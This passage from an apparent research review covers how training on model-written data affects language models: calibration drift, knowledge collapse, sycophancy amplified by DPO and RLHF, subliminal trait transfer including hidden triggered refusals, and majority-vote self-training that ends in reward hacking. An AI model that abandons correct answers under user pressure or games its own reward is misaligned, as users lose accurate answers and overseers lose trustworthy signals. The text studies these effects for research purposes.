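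Outside verification also has limits. Sumit and colleagues cite *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), which found that filtering with an outside verifier helps at first, but that the gains later stall or even reverse if the verifier ever makes mistakes. A later section covers whether filtering by majority vote among a model's answers can entrench mistakes.

### Overconfidence from repeated revision

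Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also found that models became more overconfident over rounds of what they call self-improvement. In most of their experiments, a model answered a question, then repeatedly wrote feedback on its answer and revised it. They used MMLU questions to test Llama-2-7B-chat and a version of Llama 8B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Calibration error tended to rise over the rounds, and by the fifth, the models' high-confidence answers were less accurate than at the start.

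This is weak evidence about training, because revising an answer leaves the model's weights unchanged. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both models in one set of experiments, but on a dataset of corrections from an earlier study. Fine-tuning improved calibration for Llama-2 and worsened it for the distilled model. The rise in calibration error is also ambiguous in places. Llama-2 became less accurate as it revised its answers, and falling accuracy raises the error even if confidence stays the same.

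Their results on recalibration are more relevant. Recalibrating once, after all the revisions, gave the lowest calibration error, and a correction made only at the start did not last. (According to the abstract, recalibrating after every round is better, but the results and conclusion do not support this.) A temperature fitted to an early version of a model can therefore become outdated, as it did in the self-training loop.

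### Does calibration fail before accuracy?

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* that confidence goes wrong before accuracy does, which could give developers an early warning. They trained Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes, on mixtures of ordinary and model-written examples. Their clearest case is a 6.9-billion-parameter model that learned grade-school mathematics from data that was 30 per cent synthetic.

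| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.1% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

On these figures, calibration worsened sharply in the first round while accuracy held steady. Du and colleagues propose that the model at first grows more confident in wrong patterns that are still too weak to change its answers, and that further training strengthens those patterns until they do. They recommend investigating whenever calibration error rises by more than half. In their experiments, a rise of that size predicted a significant fall in accuracy one round later with 91 per cent precision.

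Elsewhere, the same paper gives this model's accuracy after round 1 as 19.3 per cent, for the same test and the same share of synthetic data. If that figure is correct, accuracy fell by 4.8 points in the first round and there was no early warning. The fall would also account for most of the six-point increase in the gap between average confidence and accuracy in that round, without the model becoming much more confident. The paper offers no way to tell which figure is right.

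Sumit and colleagues tested the same idea and wrote the rules of the test into their analysis code before the main runs. One of the three runs of the standard loop supported it. The other two were inconclusive because raw calibration error changed by less than 0.02, the minimum they had set.

Their result is not strong evidence against the idea that calibration changes before accuracy either. The starting model was already so overconfident that its raw calibration error had little room to grow. Its accuracy also never deteriorated, so there was no decline that a change in calibration could have preceded. Measured from a calibrated start, confidence moved by five points while accuracy barely changed, which fits the idea. But a developer who treated that drift as a warning would have seen no decline in accuracy through all five rounds.

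### When knowledge fades and confidence stays

The models in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did lose accuracy. The researchers repeatedly trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 64-token passages in which a quarter, half or all of the text came from the previous generation of the model. They tested each generation with questions on history, geography, religion and general facts, and they describe three stages. The model first answers well, then gives wrong answers that are still fluent and correctly formatted, which they call "confidently wrong", and finally gives incoherent answers.

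One question asked why the Spanish came to the Americas, according to a passage about Hernando Cortés. In the chain trained with a quarter synthetic text, the starting model chose the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. By generation 6, the model chose the wrong answer, "Escaping oppression at home", with a probability of 0.936, which rose to 0.982 by generation 10. With half synthetic text, the same wrong answer appeared by generation 4.

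In this example the model lost the right answer but kept almost all of its confidence, which never rose above its starting level. In the self-training loop, the model kept most of its knowledge and grew more confident. Both look like overconfidence to a user, but they need different fixes. Rescaling the confidence scores can correct a model that is too sure overall, but it can't restore a forgotten fact.

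In the fully synthetic chain, confidence was high early on and collapsed in the last stage, as the answers turned into gibberish. Keisha and colleagues measured confidence mainly by the greedy rate, the share of answers in which every token was the one the model rated most probable. This measure is crude because it counts a token that was barely more probable than the next the same as one with a probability of 99 per cent. Even so, the collapse suggests that a model can become overconfident during a long chain and later lose that overconfidence.

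The researchers delayed the loss of knowledge by training on passages about the test subject. When they used text about world religions, the model's accuracy on that subject fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 for general text, and its confidence stayed moderate. This supports the view that the confident errors came from the loss of knowledge. The evidence covers one small model and 100 questions per subject.

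### Do models hedge less?

A model also expresses confidence in words, with phrases such as "I think" and "probably". In the one long chain that counted hedges, they became more common, although a model might be expected to hedge less if self-training makes its probabilities more extreme. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, trained GPT-2 for ten rounds on its own text, and the frequency of words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "possibly" rose by 44 per cent. Over the same rounds, the model became much better at predicting its own text, with perplexity falling from 41 to 13. Question marks, which can also signal doubt, fell by 92 per cent.

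Liu argues that hedges appear mostly when a model samples at random, and that each round of training then makes them more common. This explanation seems incomplete because, by the zero-gradient argument, training on faithful samples would not change the frequency of hedges on average. But Liu's samples were not faithful. The software lowered the temperature slightly, cut off unlikely tokens and penalised repeated words, and any of these settings could have favoured hedges. GPT-2 was also writing free text, so a "perhaps" had no particular connection to whether an answer was right.

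A model can write training text with far fewer hedges if it is shown the solution first. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 difficult mathematics problems and counted ten words linked to uncertainty, including "perhaps", "might" and "wait". Without help, the model used an average of 182.5 of these words per answer. With a full correct solution in the prompt, it used 8.8. Its answers were also much shorter, but the rate still fell from about 14 to about 5 such words per 1,000 tokens.

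Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers of either kind. The table shows its scores on two mathematics tests.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Answers written alone | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

Every answer in both sets was correct, so a filter that checks only final answers would have accepted them all. The damage came from training on answers written with the solution in view, when the model had no need to express doubt. This taught it to write in the same assured way without the solution. The two sets differed in length and content as well as hedging, so the comparison alone can't show that the missing hedges caused the lower scores.

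In a narrower test, reported in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers told models to reason without expressing doubt, then trained each model on 800 of its own correct answers. The trained models corrected themselves less often, which suggests that removing expressions of doubt can affect how a model works as well as how it sounds.

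Synthetic text can also teach a model to express uncertainty when its answers are more likely to be wrong. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text that uses symbols to mark claims as confident or uncertain. In models with about 350 million parameters or more, answers were less factual on average when uncertainty symbols dominated the reasoning, so a reader could use the symbols to help judge an answer's reliability. In a model with 56 million parameters, factual accuracy was 17 per cent whichever kind of symbol dominated.

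## Do models trained on model-written data agree more with the user?

Training on other models' answers can make a language model much more likely to give in to a user. In the best-documented case, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 became more than twice as likely to abandon a correct answer after one stage of such training. But models already defer to users to some extent before developers train them on any preference data, so it matters which kind of agreement grew and when it began.

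### Deference and capitulation

Yao and colleagues tested models at successive stages of training to find where sycophancy originates. They used 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five open model families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each family included a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and at least one checkpoint from post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Reinforcement learning and training on preference pairs often follow.

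To measure deference, the researchers placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. Counting changed answers would have mixed up the influence of the claim with how firmly the model held its answer. They therefore read the probability that the model gave each option, and defined the gap as the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one:

gap = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

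The push is how much the claim shrinks the gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80 per cent and answer B 10 per cent. The gap between them, measured as the log of their ratio, is ln 8, or 2.1. After a claim in favour of B, the probabilities are 60 and 30 per cent, and the gap is 0.7. The claim has reduced the gap by 1.4, but the model keeps its answer. The same reduction would change the answer of a model that started at 50 and 25 per cent, because its gap was only 0.7. The claim influenced both models equally, but a count of changed answers would make the first look more resistant.

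Post-training widened the gap by a factor of between about 2 and 20. Post-trained models therefore tended to change their answers less often than their base models on this test, even though the claims pushed them at least as much. Every base model already deferred to sources and gave some more weight than others. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons, such as a professor's claim against that of a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The base model and its released version gave more weight to the same source in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the effect came from merely mentioning an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" pushed models toward B at least half as much as a professor's statement that the answer was B.

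The pattern was different for capitulation, where the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" after the model answered. The base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model abandoned right answers more often than its base model, at every level of firmness. Even on the 20 per cent of questions they answered most firmly, the released models abandoned between 6 and 52 per cent of their right answers. The effect was stronger when the user named an alternative by replying "I think the answer is B". Post-trained models then switched on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had got right, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the user said this before asking the question.

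Yao and colleagues use the distinction to reconcile earlier studies. Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) and Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in base models when they tested agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt. Hong and colleagues (2025) tested assistants under pressure in conversation and found that alignment training increased sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured both behaviours, but only in models that had already learned to follow instructions, and traced them to a preference for agreeable answers. One result still doesn't fit, because Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge.

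Preference training therefore can't be where deference starts, although it may strengthen it. Capitulation appears at the stages where developers rely most on model-written data, but the timing alone doesn't show that the data causes it. In the Tülu 3 family, capitulation peaked after supervised fine-tuning and fell at the preference stage, while in OLMo-2 it rose at every stage. The tests also scored only a single-letter answer, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

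### Olmo 3 at the preference stage

Blank and colleagues studied how often Olmo 3, whose developers published its data and intermediate checkpoints, gives in to users' objections. They used 1,000 general-knowledge questions that every model in their study had answered correctly. After each right answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." None of the objections suggested another answer. A model's sycophancy rate is the share of these exchanges in which it switched to a wrong answer. Olmo 3's rate was 12.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6 per cent after the preference stage and 33.0 per cent after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

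The preference data had two main parts. One half was the set of pairs described earlier, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. In the other half, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on the Qwen half alone raised the sycophancy rate to 38.1 per cent, while training on the judged half alone raised it to 21.1 per cent.

Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B did so 0.6 per cent of the time. After training on the Qwen half, the student was almost three times as sycophantic as Qwen3-32B, the model whose answers it had learned to prefer. Both answered the same questions, so this is amplification in the strict sense. Each model was tested on 11,000 exchanges, so chance in the test can't explain a difference this large.

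When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the student's rate fell to 0.6 per cent. The prompts and answers were the same in both runs, so the labels must have made the difference. But the student trained on the swapped labels lacked sound judgement. It still gave in 81.7 per cent of the time when the user named a particular wrong answer, and its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56.3 to 39.3 per cent, partly because the test cut off its long-winded answers.

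On that harder test, Olmo 3 was at 97.5 per cent before the preference stage and stayed at about that level afterwards. The amplification therefore appears only with objections that leave the alternative open, where the rate had room to rise.

### How a student can overshoot its teacher

Olmo 3 learns from preference pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method gives each answer y an implicit reward:

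r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability the model assigned to answer y before this stage, π(y) is the probability it assigns now, and β is a setting that controls how far π moves from π₀. DPO treats the difference r(a) − r(b) as the log-odds that a, rather than b, is the chosen answer, and adjusts the model to fit these odds to the labels as well as possible.

Now suppose that model C wrote every chosen answer and model R every rejected one. If we see two answers, a and b, without their labels, Bayes' rule gives the odds that C wrote a and R wrote b:

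odds = [p_C(a) × p_R(b)] / [p_C(b) × p_R(a)]

The logarithm of these odds is ln(p_C(a)/p_R(a)) − ln(p_C(b)/p_R(b)). This has the same form as r(a) − r(b), so DPO fits the labels best when, apart from a constant, r(y) = ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)). Substituting the definition of r gives the student's new probabilities, up to a common scaling factor:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × (p_C(y) / p_R(y))^(1/β)

The student learns the ratio between the two writers' probabilities rather than the habits of either writer. Suppose C gives in to users 4 per cent of the time, R gives in 1 per cent of the time, the student starts at 12 per cent, and β is 1. Training multiplies the student's probability of giving in by 4, and its probability of not giving in by 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97. After rescaling the two to add up to 1, the student gives in 36 per cent of the time, nine times as often as C. Plain fine-tuning on C's answers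 would instead move the student towards 4 per cent.

Blank and colleagues tested this idea by training 15 more students on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows some of the pairs. All the students had a sycophancy rate of 12.5 per cent before training.

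| Writer of chosen answers | Writer of rejected answers | Ratio of their rates | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 22.5 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 9 | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 1.9 | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 1.7 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 1.3 | 6.6% |
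| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 0.8 | 24.5% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 0.6 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.04 | 0.6% |

The OLMo-2 pairs support the theory over the simpler explanation that students become more sycophantic whenever a larger model writes the chosen answers. In that family, the smaller model is more sycophantic than the larger one. The student's sycophancy rate rose when the smaller model wrote the chosen answers and hardly changed when the larger one did.

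The results for pairs of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B contradict the theory. The two models capitulate at similar rates, so the student's rate should have changed little, and should have fallen slightly when Qwen3-14B wrote the chosen answers. Instead it almost doubled, and it fell by half when the two models swapped roles. Another difference between them, perhaps the quality of their answers, probably affects capitulation too. The derivation is also about the probabilities of answers in the training data, while the researchers measured how the student reacted to objections, which that data hardly contains. The derivation is therefore better at explaining why a ratio should matter than at predicting the size of the effect.

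Even this method does not always amplify the teacher's sycophancy. The student that learned from OLMo-2-7B became more sycophantic but remained far below its teacher's 46.4 per cent.

Most of the increase under DPO seems to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on all the chosen answers without showing it the rejected ones, its rate of agreement with the user rose to 21.3 per cent, an increase less than half as large as under DPO. Many models wrote those answers, so comparing Olmo 3 with Qwen3-32B alone can't show whether this smaller increase was copying or amplification. Six other training objectives that use a contrast produced rates between 32.4 and 44.5 per cent, although two of the resulting models often failed to give a readable answer.

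### Why filtering the examples fails

Blank and colleagues found almost no sycophantic examples in the preference data that a developer could delete to prevent the rise. Only 4 per cent of the data consists of conversations with more than one turn, and a search found just 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact. In those 11, the chosen and rejected answers both complied with the user's request and differed only in quality.

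They then tried filtering the preference pairs by the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They measured how activations on the test questions changed between the checkpoints before and after the preference stage, then ranked every pair by how closely the difference between its chosen and rejected answers matched that change. In earlier work by other researchers, deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63 per cent. Deleting as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce Olmo 3's sycophancy.

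Selecting the worst examples made little difference either. The researchers used another scoring method to find the 25,000 pairs expected to teach the most sycophancy, and compared them with 25,000 random pairs. With Olmo 3's own training settings, the two sets produced equally sycophantic students. The number of pairs mattered much more. Students trained on 10,000 random pairs from the Qwen half reached 14.3 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for 50,000 pairs and 33.0 per cent for 100,000.

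We would expect this if the student is learning how the two models that wrote the answers differ. Every pair compares the same two models, so each pair contains a little evidence of all the ways they differ, including ways unrelated to the prompt. After a filter removes the most suspicious pairs, tens of thousands of others still point in the same direction. Of the four causes set out earlier, the source of the answers determines the direction of the change, and the contrastive objective makes the change large.

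Blank and colleagues suggest instead using models with similar sycophancy rates to write the answers, for example by having a judge select answers from a large pool of models. Tülu 3 was trained using a pool of this kind, and its sycophancy rate fell from 11.4 to 7.0 per cent at the preference stage, in line with what Yao and colleagues observed. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0 per cent. That is again about twice the rate of Qwen3-32B, so the amplification isn't unique to Olmo 3.

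### When the reward favours agreement

Preference data can also teach agreement more directly, if the people or models that label it prefer agreeable answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this route in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, which a developer has trained to predict which answers people prefer. In the idealised case, the result is

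π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(k × r(y))

where k measures how hard the training pursues the reward. This is the DPO formula again, with k in place of 1/β.

Let A be 1 if an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be exp(k × r), where r is the answer's reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that the rate of wrong agreement changes by exactly Cov(A, w)/w̄, with the covariance and average taken over the original model's answers. This is the selection term of the Price equation, described earlier. Here, the reward determines how much each answer contributes to the next version of the model.

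For example, suppose a model wrongly agrees 20 per cent of the time, and that agreeing answers earn a reward of 1 while corrections earn 0.5. The rate rises to 29 per cent with k at 1 and to 65 per cent with k at 4. If the model starts at 1 per cent, the rate rises to only 1.6 per cent with k at 1. The effect is largest when the model's answers are split between agreeing and correcting, and the rate falls if corrections earn more than agreement. Since the model wrote all the answers, any rise here is amplification caused by selection.

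When training is gentle and the reward model fits the preferences well, the reward favours agreement if the average log-odds that labellers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive. These can be negative even if labellers prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, and 1 per cent of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are slightly negative, because the one strong preference for the correction outweighs the nine mild preferences for agreement.

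To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, wrong agreement rose on the questions where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. That test involved no training, but a version of the model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

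Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would prevent a rise in agreement, a penalty subtracted from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would exactly cancel the advantage of agreement. They did not train a model with this correction, and it depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is hard when a user only hints at a belief.

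This theory doesn't explain Olmo 3. Blank and colleagues had a language model score every preference pair for agreement with the user, and found it in 5.9 per cent of chosen answers and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen 10.6 per cent of the time. The pairs therefore discouraged agreement with false claims, yet the student learned to give in to users.

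Human labellers may also favour agreement less than researchers often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three datasets of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Labellers chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user's claim was valid and agreement was appropriate.

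The one large exception was a margin of 23.4 points for mistaken claims about morality or relationships in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that having people label answers to their own questions would strengthen the bias, because people who share a misconception favour answers that confirm it. The result fits that conjecture, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

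Model judges can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Those for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". For each value, a second set favoured its opposite. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, with a model judge using one set of instructions in each run.

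After 1,000 steps, the models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases on average, compared with 36.9 per cent for the opposite instructions and 37.9 per cent for a neutral judge. The difference had the same direction for all 20 values, but it was small, and the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the effect varied in direction. The experiment compares trained models with each other, so it shows that a judge's instructions can raise agreement, but not that the models agreed more than they did before training.

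### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Olmo 3's preference data contained ordinary answers to ordinary requests, but a student model can also pick up a teacher model's trait from text unrelated to that trait, such as the cat-preferring teacher's number sequences described earlier. Alex Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They also found it when the student trained on computer code or step-by-step reasoning. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model.

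*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a student model can pick up a teacher's preference from unrelated data. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly one direction, even while it writes numbers. Training on those numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction, which in the student also corresponds to liking cats. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the effect. For some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, the direction did not change the model's stated preferences, and students did not pick up a liking for them. This account would also explain why the teacher and student must usually match, since different models represent the same idea with different directions.

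The effect is fragile and depends on both the training method and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect occurs with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but disappears when training updates all of the model's weights. One student model, trained on the output of a teacher model that favoured wolves, mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, and in 1 per cent when it used a different one. The untrained model mentioned them in 9 per cent.

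A student may also pick up something other than the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, animal or city and measured how much the student's probability rose for each of 30 possible favourites. In 678 of 900 cases, a different favourite gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) argues that if every teacher in an experiment loves the trait, the results can't show whether students acquire the preference or only the concept. These studies establish that something passes from teacher to student, but they mostly compare the student with its earlier self, so they don't show whether it copied the teacher's trait or amplified it.

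Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, applied the method to sycophancy. They trained one copy of GPT-2 to agree with users' false statements, and it did so more than 90 per cent of the time. They then had it write sequences of random numbers. They trained a second copy, the student, to correct false statements. After the student trained on 250 of the number sequences, its sycophancy rate was about 94 per cent, and it stayed within about ten points of that with up to 8,000 sequences.

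The student ended up agreeing with the user about as often as its teacher did, so this looks like copying, although the teacher already agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, which left little room for amplification. The measurement is also weak. A small program judged the answers by comparing sentences for similar meaning, and it could easily count a correction as agreement, because both repeat the user's claim.

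### Which traits survive

Some traits do not pass to students through a teacher's text at all. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared two hidden properties by training some teachers on the questions of a difficult science test and others to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as a certain set of words. Students then trained on number sequences the teachers wrote or on the teachers' answers to ordinary questions. Some students trained only on the text, while others also learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next token.

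Training on the teachers' text passed on some of their knowledge of the test. The teachers scored 57 and 65 per cent, and training on their answers to ordinary questions raised the students' average from 26 to 31 per cent. Training on their number sequences instead raised it to 29 per cent, but that result is less certain. In a control with one student, numbers from a teacher that had never been exposed to the test produced more than half of that student's gain, and the remaining difference was three questions.

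Students hardly picked up the refusals from the teachers' text. The teachers refused almost every request that contained the trigger, while students that saw only their text refused 1.7 per cent of them, slightly less than untrained models did. Students that matched the teachers' probabilities refused up to 85.5 per cent. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a broad property affects what a teacher writes in many places, whereas a conditional habit does not affect text where the condition never arises. They ran most of the experiments only once.

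Capitulation also looks conditional, since it occurs only when a user objects, and Olmo 3's preference data contains almost no objections. Yet it passed through sampled answers from a Qwen teacher to a student in another model family. This may be because capitulation depends on a broader trait, such as a general readiness to revise, that also affects ordinary answers. The variety of the prompts may also have helped. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the training prompts cover many subjects. Neither explanation has been tested directly in Olmo 3.

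Nearly all of these experiments cover a single generation. The effect of a second round would depend on which model writes the next set of answers. If Olmo 3's student from the Qwen half wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B still wrote the rejected ones, the ratio between their sycophancy rates would rise from 22.5 to about 63, and the theory would predict a further increase. If the student wrote both answers in every pair and a judge chose between them, the ratio would be 1, and any change would depend on the judge.

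Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a test over many rounds, because in reinforcement learning the model keeps training on its own new answers. The difference between their two kinds of instructions was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when training ended.

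## Does a model that votes on or grades its own answers entrench its mistakes?

In the experiments on sycophancy, people or other models usually decided which answers were better. A developer without known correct answers or an outside judge can leave that decision to the model, by rewarding the answer it gives most often or by asking it to grade its own work. Both methods reward the model for answers it already favors. Accuracy often rises anyway, but a model can become more accurate overall while growing more certain of its remaining mistakes.

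### How majority-vote training works

In majority-vote training, the model writes many answers to each question, often 32 or 64. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and answers that match it get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely, and the updated model votes on the next batch.

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the model gives the wrong one 60 per cent of the time. With five votes, the wrong answer wins if it gets at least three, which happens 68 per cent of the time. If the model then learns to give each answer as often as that answer wins the vote, the wrong answer's share rises to 68 per cent after one round, 81 after two and 95 after three. A wrong answer that starts at 40 per cent falls to 32, 19 and 5 per cent over the same three rounds.

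Each step of real training moves the model only part of the way, but in the same direction. If the votes split three to two, the average reward is 0.6, so training strengthens the three winning answers and weakens the other two. Once all five answers agree, none has an above-average reward, so the question no longer affects training, even if the shared answer is wrong.

Taking more votes does not help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, that answer wins about 88 per cent of the time with 33 votes and 95 per cent with 65. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of error. A small sample of votes can miss the model's most likely answer, and extra votes reduce that error exponentially. If the most likely answer is itself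 wrong, extra votes only make the vote select it more reliably. With more than two possible answers, a wrong one can win without a majority, for example with 30 per cent of the votes if the right answer has 25 per cent and the rest are scattered.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each. It is right 60 per cent of the time on 70 of them and 40 per cent of the time on the other 30, so its average accuracy is 54 per cent. If it trains on its own majority answers until it always gives the same answer to each question, it will always be right on the 70 and always wrong on the 30. Its accuracy will rise to 70 per cent, but it will no longer give the right answers to the 30 questions that it used to get right fairly often.

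### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues used the method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on each of three sets of mathematics problems. They then tested the model on three competitions that were not in the training data. At its best, voting roughly doubled the model's accuracy with every training set. With two of the sets, it did about as well as training with the correct answers.

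The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 harder problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did in training with correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply. Training with correct answers kept improving the model beyond that point. Training on one of the easier sets for more than two passes also led to a collapse.

As accuracy fell, the reward for agreement suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. The failure differs from the one in the voting example, where the model still responds to each question but settles on the answer it gives most often.

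Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. One was to stop training early, using correct answers for 1 per cent of the problems to find the peak. Another was to train on the easiest third of the problems, which they could pick without correct answers by choosing those with the largest majorities. The third was to collect all the votes from the original model before training began. The labels then differ from question to question, so the model can't earn a high reward by always giving the same answer. But the original model's wrong votes stay in the labels.

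Training on a small set was also more stable. When the model trained on the 30 problems of one competition, its repeated attempts at nearly every problem ended up agreeing on a single answer, but its accuracy stayed high. The researchers suggest that the model quickly settled on an answer to each question and then had nothing left to learn, whereas training on a constant supply of new questions keeps rewarding any shortcut to agreement.

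He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with several rewards that a model derives from its own output, including its confidence, in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They argue that all such rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences. This helps when the model tends to be confident where it is right, and fails badly otherwise. In their experiments, when the collapse came depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices.

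### How much do frozen labels recover?

In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) compared several sources of labels on about 14,000 of the DAPO problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics and science tests.

| Source of labels | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| Votes by the current model | 42.2% | 30.6% |
| Votes by the frozen model | 43.1% | 32.8% |
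| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 35.8% |
| Correct answers | 51.4% | 39.6% |

Training on frozen labels worked slightly better than training on fresh votes for both models, but far worse than training on correct answers. RESTRAIN, the researchers' own method, gives some credit to every answer in proportion to its votes, penalises all the answers to a question when none has much support, and gives less weight to questions on which the frozen model's answers varied more. They designed it after finding that small majorities were often wrong, and that the right answer often appeared among 64 samples even when it lost the vote.

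For Qwen3-4B, RESTRAIN nearly matches training on correct answers on average, but largely because of its better results on the two science-heavy tests. On the four mathematics tests, it averaged 46 per cent, compared with 49 for training on correct answers and 40 for ordinary voting. The result still shows that a model's samples contain useful information that a simple vote does not use.

### When the majority is wrong

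The most extreme case of entrenchment comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. The model started with only 0.8 per cent accuracy, so nearly all its pseudo-labels were wrong. During training, its accuracy fell the short distance to zero, while the share of samples that gave the most common answer approached 100 per cent. Anyone who used this agreement to judge reliability would have considered the model almost perfectly reliable.

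He et al. report that small datasets can prevent collapse even if the model's initial preferences are all wrong, but a set of 30 problems did not prevent it here.

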